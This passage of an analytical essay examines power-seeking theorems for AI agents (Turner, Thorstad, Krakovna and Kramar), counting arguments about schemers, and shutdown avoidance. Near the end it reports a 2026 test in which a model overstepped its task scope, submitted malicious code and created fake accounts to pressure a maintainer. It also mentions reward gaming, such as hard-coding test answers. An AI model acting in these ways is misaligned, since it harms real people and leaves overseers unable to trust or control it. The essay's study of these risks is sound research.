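Turner had answered a related objection three years before Thorstad published the example. Critics had argued that one apparent end state could be a million similar ones, so the results depended on how someone chose to draw the model. In *MDPs are not subjective* (2021), Turner replied that the task's dynamics and the agent's interface determine the model. The interface is how designers encode what the agent observes and can do. A Pac-Man agent might observe the game screen, for example. Anyone who claims that the screen showing death by the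 red ghost is really "5 googolplex" different states is making a false claim about this encoding, and others can check it.

On the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, one commenter objected that someone still has to choose the interface. A Pac-Man agent might distinguish only the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Death and survival would then have one end state each, so survival would no longer account for most of the end states. Turner answered that an agent's interface is an empirical matter and that the theory makes a prediction for each interface. Turner thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice would make little difference in practice.

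Turner's reply works against someone who merely redescribes an environment, but Thorstad changes the environment, so the reply does not rule out Dreamland. Turner even accepted that if reward functions really could distinguish 5 googolplex versions of death, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately. In Thorstad's dilemma, this amounts to accepting that most agents would enter Dreamland.

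### Rewards that depend on features

Turner's later work offers a better answer. In 2022, Turner conceded that the theorems had treated every rearrangement of a goal as another goal people might specify, and called this assumption unrealistic. Developers reward features they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns in football, rather than choosing a separate reward for each of a trillion states. Most rearrangements of a game's score follow no simple rule.

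Turner then extended the results to rewards that are weighted sums of features. In one example, an agent can go left, where there are two end states, or right, where there are three. Both end states on the left are triangles, while those on the right include a circle and a star. If the reward depends only on shape, there are three possible outcomes, and two of them are on the right. At least two thirds of the rearrangements of the weights therefore favour going right, whereas the theorem about individual states guaranteed only half.

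Features can also weaken the tendency. If rewards can depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead, a 1,000-to-1 majority for survival can shrink to an even split. In other cases the theorems do not apply. For example, going left might lead to a state whose two features both equal −1, and going right to a state where both equal 1. Swapping the features changes neither state, so it cannot turn a preference for left into a preference for right.

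Turner did not discuss Dreamland, so applying this work to it is analysis, not a published reply. Suppose all the dream states share the same features. They then have the same reward whatever the weights are, so Dreamland counts as one outcome however large it is. If Dreamland has its own feature, and so does each of m outcomes outside it, Dreamland is best in 1/(m + 1) of the rearrangements of the weights. With 97 dream states and three outcomes outside, its share drops from 97% to 25%.

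A defender can therefore treat the dream states alike without giving up counting. This weakens the dilemma, but the defender has to know which features the agent's values depend on. If designers rewarded the agent differently for each number of sheep, the dream states would no longer be alike, and Dreamland would regain its advantage. If the agent cared only about being on or off, most reward functions would no longer favor staying on. The theorems take the features as given, but in practice these depend on design and training.

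Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem also retains a narrower form of designer neutrality. It counts only settings in a chosen set of plausible ones. To show that plausible settings favouring the larger group of outcomes outnumber those favouring the smaller group by at least n to 1, they require each plausible setting that favours the smaller group to have n rearrangements of its own that are also plausible and favour the larger group. In the simplified Pac-Man case, suppose only the two settings that favour death are plausible. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's then gives an implausible setting, so the theorem does not apply.

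Turner thinks that the ways people specify objectives are flexible enough for this condition to hold in the appropriate situations, but this is a judgment about practice that the proofs do not establish. Even where the condition holds, the theorem counts every plausible setting equally, while training could put 90% of its probability on the minority that favour shutdown.

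## From optimal policies to trained AI systems

Another problem is that the 2021 theorems are about optimal policies, and nobody builds an AI system by computing one. Turner and colleagues treated optimal policies as a reasonable model of highly intelligent agents and left the learned policies of real systems for future work. Turner later came to see this focus on optimal policies as a mistake, for reasons that only partly match Thorstad's.

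### Turner's second thoughts

Turner first weakened his claims soon after the first draft, in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019). He credited the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with spotting a problem in how the original post had interpreted its theorem. Suppose a school-leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or on to college. Trade school gives more POWER because all three careers stay open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is optimal two times in three, because trade school would only delay the two careers that require college.

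Turner accepted that this ruled out any theorem that agents always head for the most powerful states. One of the draft's results was also partly circular. It linked how often a set of options is optimal to the POWER those options contribute, but nobody could calculate that POWER without already knowing how often the options were optimal. Turner wrote that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought", though the claim that most far-sighted agents stay alive in Pac-Man still held.

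A deeper change of mind came in 2022, about what reward does in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives numerical feedback. In the simplest version of a common family of methods, each update to the system's parameters is

change = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the system takes action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The learning rate α sets the usual step size, which the reward R scales up or down. This rule does not require the system to represent R or to want more of it.

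Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The resulting updates strengthen whatever computations led the robot to pick up the rubbish, so it may come to care about rubbish and not about the button. Turner and Tadepalli likewise say in a footnote to their 2022 paper that reward changes how a network generalises but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

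If so, a count of reward functions is not a count of the goals that trained systems might have. Turner has since written, in a warning added to the old series of posts on the theorems, that it was wrong to treat reward functions as specifying goals, and has put disclaimers in the 2021 paper. Turner thinks the 2021 paper makes this mistake very strongly and the 2022 paper less so.

Critics replied that some systems do choose actions by predicted reward. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches through possible moves for those most likely to win. Simple training might also produce a system that learns to plan this way internally. Turner had limited the argument to training methods without built-in planning, which answers the AlphaZero example better than it answers the possibility of learned planning.

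In 2025 Turner conceded another gap in his argument. A language model has already learned about reward from its training text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that would rather have the reward than complete the task. A model can cheat on a programming test by hard-coding the expected answers without caring about the reward signal itself.

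### Counting functions

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, turned against counting arguments in general. He criticised an argument that training will produce "schemers", systems that hide their aims while waiting for a chance to gain power. Its premise is that many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour.

Turner's counterexample is a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 possible functions. A training set of 992 problems determines only 992 of the answers. Nearly all the functions that fit those problems get most of the others wrong, so someone counting functions would expect the network to fail on new problems, but in practice it learns to add.

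Turner named the two power-seeking papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments, and regretted the thousands of hours spent proving such theorems. In response to the memo, a commenter on the Alignment Forum pointed out that leading proponents, such as the researcher Evan Hubinger, do not endorse the version that counts functions. Hubinger says that the argument counts settings of a network's parameters. Turner agrees that counting these would be better, because many settings can produce the same behaviour, but doubts that anyone understands networks well enough to do it.

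Turner and Thorstad agree that the number of possible goals is a poor guide to which goal a system will have. Neither claims to have shown that AI is safe. Thorstad is willing to treat a reward function as an agent's values, but asks why those values would be bad and why they would lead to disempowerment. This objection would hold even if agents maximised their rewards perfectly. Turner denies that reward functions describe a trained system's values at all, so his objection would hold even if designers chose rewards carelessly.

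The memo's argument did not cover systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. Turner also listed several dangers that still worried him, including AI agents instructed to carry out large projects, misuse by states, and competitive pressure to automate decisions.

### Decisions that can be redirected

Two later papers try to extend the theorems beyond optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing a parameter redirects it toward different outcomes. The parameter can be a reward function or any other input that can be rearranged.

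This property produces the n-to-1 majorities described earlier, because each setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes has n rearrangements of its own that favour the larger. The proof does not require the agent to choose well. For example, a simple learner might try five moves many times, estimate the reward of each, and settle on the one with the highest estimate. In every orbit, reward functions that lead it to favour the other four moves over "down" outnumber those that do the reverse by at least four to one. The theorem does not cover an agent that always moves down, whatever the rewards, because such an agent is not retargetable.

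Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must leave the first room to find most of the treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to find the way out, so no choice of rewards for the items will make it leave. An algorithm that explores better can be redirected by changing those rewards. In a simplified version of one of their cases, the agent can finish with either a key from the first room or a sword from another. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave for the sword.

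They speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect, and so will show stronger tendencies to survive and gain power. On this account, the agents of 2022 could not learn behaviour as complicated as resisting shutdown, so their harmlessness was no evidence that more capable agents would be harmless too.

Turner's own objection about reward only partly applies to this version. The whole training process can be treated as the decision-maker, with the reward function as its input. The trained system doesn't have to want reward, as long as rearranging the rewards changes what it does in the required way. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that it would, because different rewards would produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

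Turner and Tadepalli label this as speculation, and Thorstad replies that it goes well beyond what they prove and needs a detailed argument of its own. His objections to the 2021 theorems also apply to this theorem, since it still only counts settings and does not establish disempowerment. Turner and Tadepalli also say that the results are no cause for concern if the AI is aligned with human interests.

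### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar more directly address the objection that goals are not random. They consider only goals compatible with training, meaning reward functions under which everything the system learned to do in training was optimal.

More than one goal can fit the same training. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit its experience. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

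Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or go on to other states that it never visited in training. Shutting down gives a reward T once. Suppose the agent can instead keep returning to another state with reward r, and that its visits, after discounting, add up to V. Shutting down is better than returning only if T > V × r. If so, and if V is greater than 1, as it will be for a patient enough agent, swapping the two rewards makes returning better, because returning is then worth V × T and shutting down is worth only r.

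The swap does not affect the states seen in training, so they conclude that the new goal is still compatible with training. With n such states to return to, at least n times as many rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down. If the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from the compatible goals, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine states.

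The result depends heavily on some of its assumptions. One is that rewards cannot be negative, so staying on never lowers the agent's total reward. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would shut down at once to avoid further losses. Another is that the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state seen in training.

The proof needs the reverse too, although Krakovna and Kramar do not list it: the agent must have been unable to reach the new states during training, as when they belong to a separate level of a game. Otherwise, moving a large reward to one of them could have made a different action best in training, so the rearranged goal would no longer be compatible with training.

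The uniform draw is the hardest assumption to defend, and Krakovna and Kramar suggest that future work examine it. Under this assumption, training rules out goals that conflict with it but gives no information about anything the system has not yet met. That fails in Turner's addition example, where the 992 problems leave every other answer open in principle, but the network gets new answers right because it has learned a general rule. A system might likewise carry over a general concern for people's instructions or a general habit of finishing its task whatever the consequences, and the theorem does not show which is more likely.

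Krakovna and Kramar partly answer Thorstad's complaint about designers, since the goals they consider must at least fit what designers rewarded. But the complaint still applies in the new situation, where their result depends entirely on the count. Thorstad also lists their theorem among those that concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown but not seeking power over people.

### The wise fool problem

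One of Thorstad's 2024 challenges, the "wise fool problem", concerns the kind of mind these models describe. Many arguments assume agents that are wise enough to overpower humanity, despite starting with few resources and facing active opposition, but too foolish to understand or respond to the reasons not to.

He compared this with psychology. Researchers can describe much animal behaviour with reinforcement learning, but human thought also involves reasoning and planning with complex representations, which simple reward learners lack. A system able to defeat humanity would presumably need at least these abilities. Thorstad added that a system trained on a simple signal may still develop rich internal processes in order to score well. This is close to Turner's view of reward, though Thorstad used it to argue that the models are too crude.

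This challenge is one of Thorstad's weaker objections to the theorems. A Markov decision process describes what an agent can bring about and which outcomes it prefers, not how it thinks, so a very sophisticated agent's choices might still fit a reward function. An agent could also understand the reasons against a plan without caring about them, as Thorstad accepted elsewhere in the paper. The challenge is a better objection to the counting, since an agent that thinks about what shutdown would mean has no reason to treat it as just one state among many.

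The 2026 version no longer lists the wise fool problem as a challenge. Much of the idea reappears in its new section on misalignment, where Thorstad argues that language models understand morality too well to make the mistakes the classic stories describe.

### How bad misalignment would have to be

Thorstad reconstructs the argument from misalignment as having two premises: people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents, and misaligned agents would probably pursue things such as power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He replies that the premises need different meanings of "misaligned". If any undesirable goal makes a system misaligned, even slightly overvaluing people drinking green tea, then misalignment is almost certain, but nobody expects such mild misalignment to end in catastrophe.

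Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system gives far too little weight to the badness of some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values other goals so much that achievable progress on them outweighs that badness. A system can be misaligned in this second way even if it cares about people.

One reason to expect severe misalignment is that designers may reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments. In a real but much smaller case, an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry ones. A system may also learn the wrong goal from good feedback. One agent trained to open chests with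 keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Such goals may also be hard to detect, especially if a system has a reason to hide them.

Thorstad answers that these real examples come from simple systems. To test Russell's story, he asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it replied that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives "efficiently, not to create unnecessary harm". It also rejected a plan to hoard keys and leave the chests shut. Thorstad concludes that systems trained on a wide range of human knowledge are much less likely to misread their goals so badly.

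The exchange is good evidence that Russell's system need not misunderstand its instructions, but weaker evidence about how it would act. GPT-4o had no laboratory, no task to finish and no means of acting on its answer, and the second question stated the immoral plan explicitly. An agent in the middle of a long task has to notice for itself that a promising step would hurt someone, and then abandon that step.

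### A test of conduct

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, observed a model in that position. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models. In 9 of the 43 runs (about 21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

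In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This was an attempt at a supply-chain attack, a type of attack that reaches victims through software they rely on. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and also questioned the model about what the task allowed. It frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. During the task, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. They found similar results in models from other developers.

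This is a problem for the inference from moral understanding to good conduct. Mythos 5 could correctly answer a question much like the one Thorstad put to GPT-4o, but it often attacked anyway. Its reasoning that the targets were simulated makes it harder to say that it knowingly chose to hurt anyone. But a system that can convince itself there is no victim is not much safer than one that doesn't care about hurting people.

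Mythos 5 was trying to complete a narrow task that people had given it, and it took no unsanctioned action in 34 of the 43 runs. The incident therefore does not show a system pursuing human disempowerment. The attack resembles Russell's cancer story in that a system with an ordinary goal took a harmful shortcut, but its scale was much smaller. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have moral failings and asks why they should become catastrophic. This test does not answer that question.

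The attack does not vindicate the theorems either. Counting reward functions played no part in predicting it, and it looks more like the danger that Turner still took seriously in 2024, that of an agent instructed to finish a demanding job. It does give some support to the worry about detection. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor, and recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thinks nothing is real.
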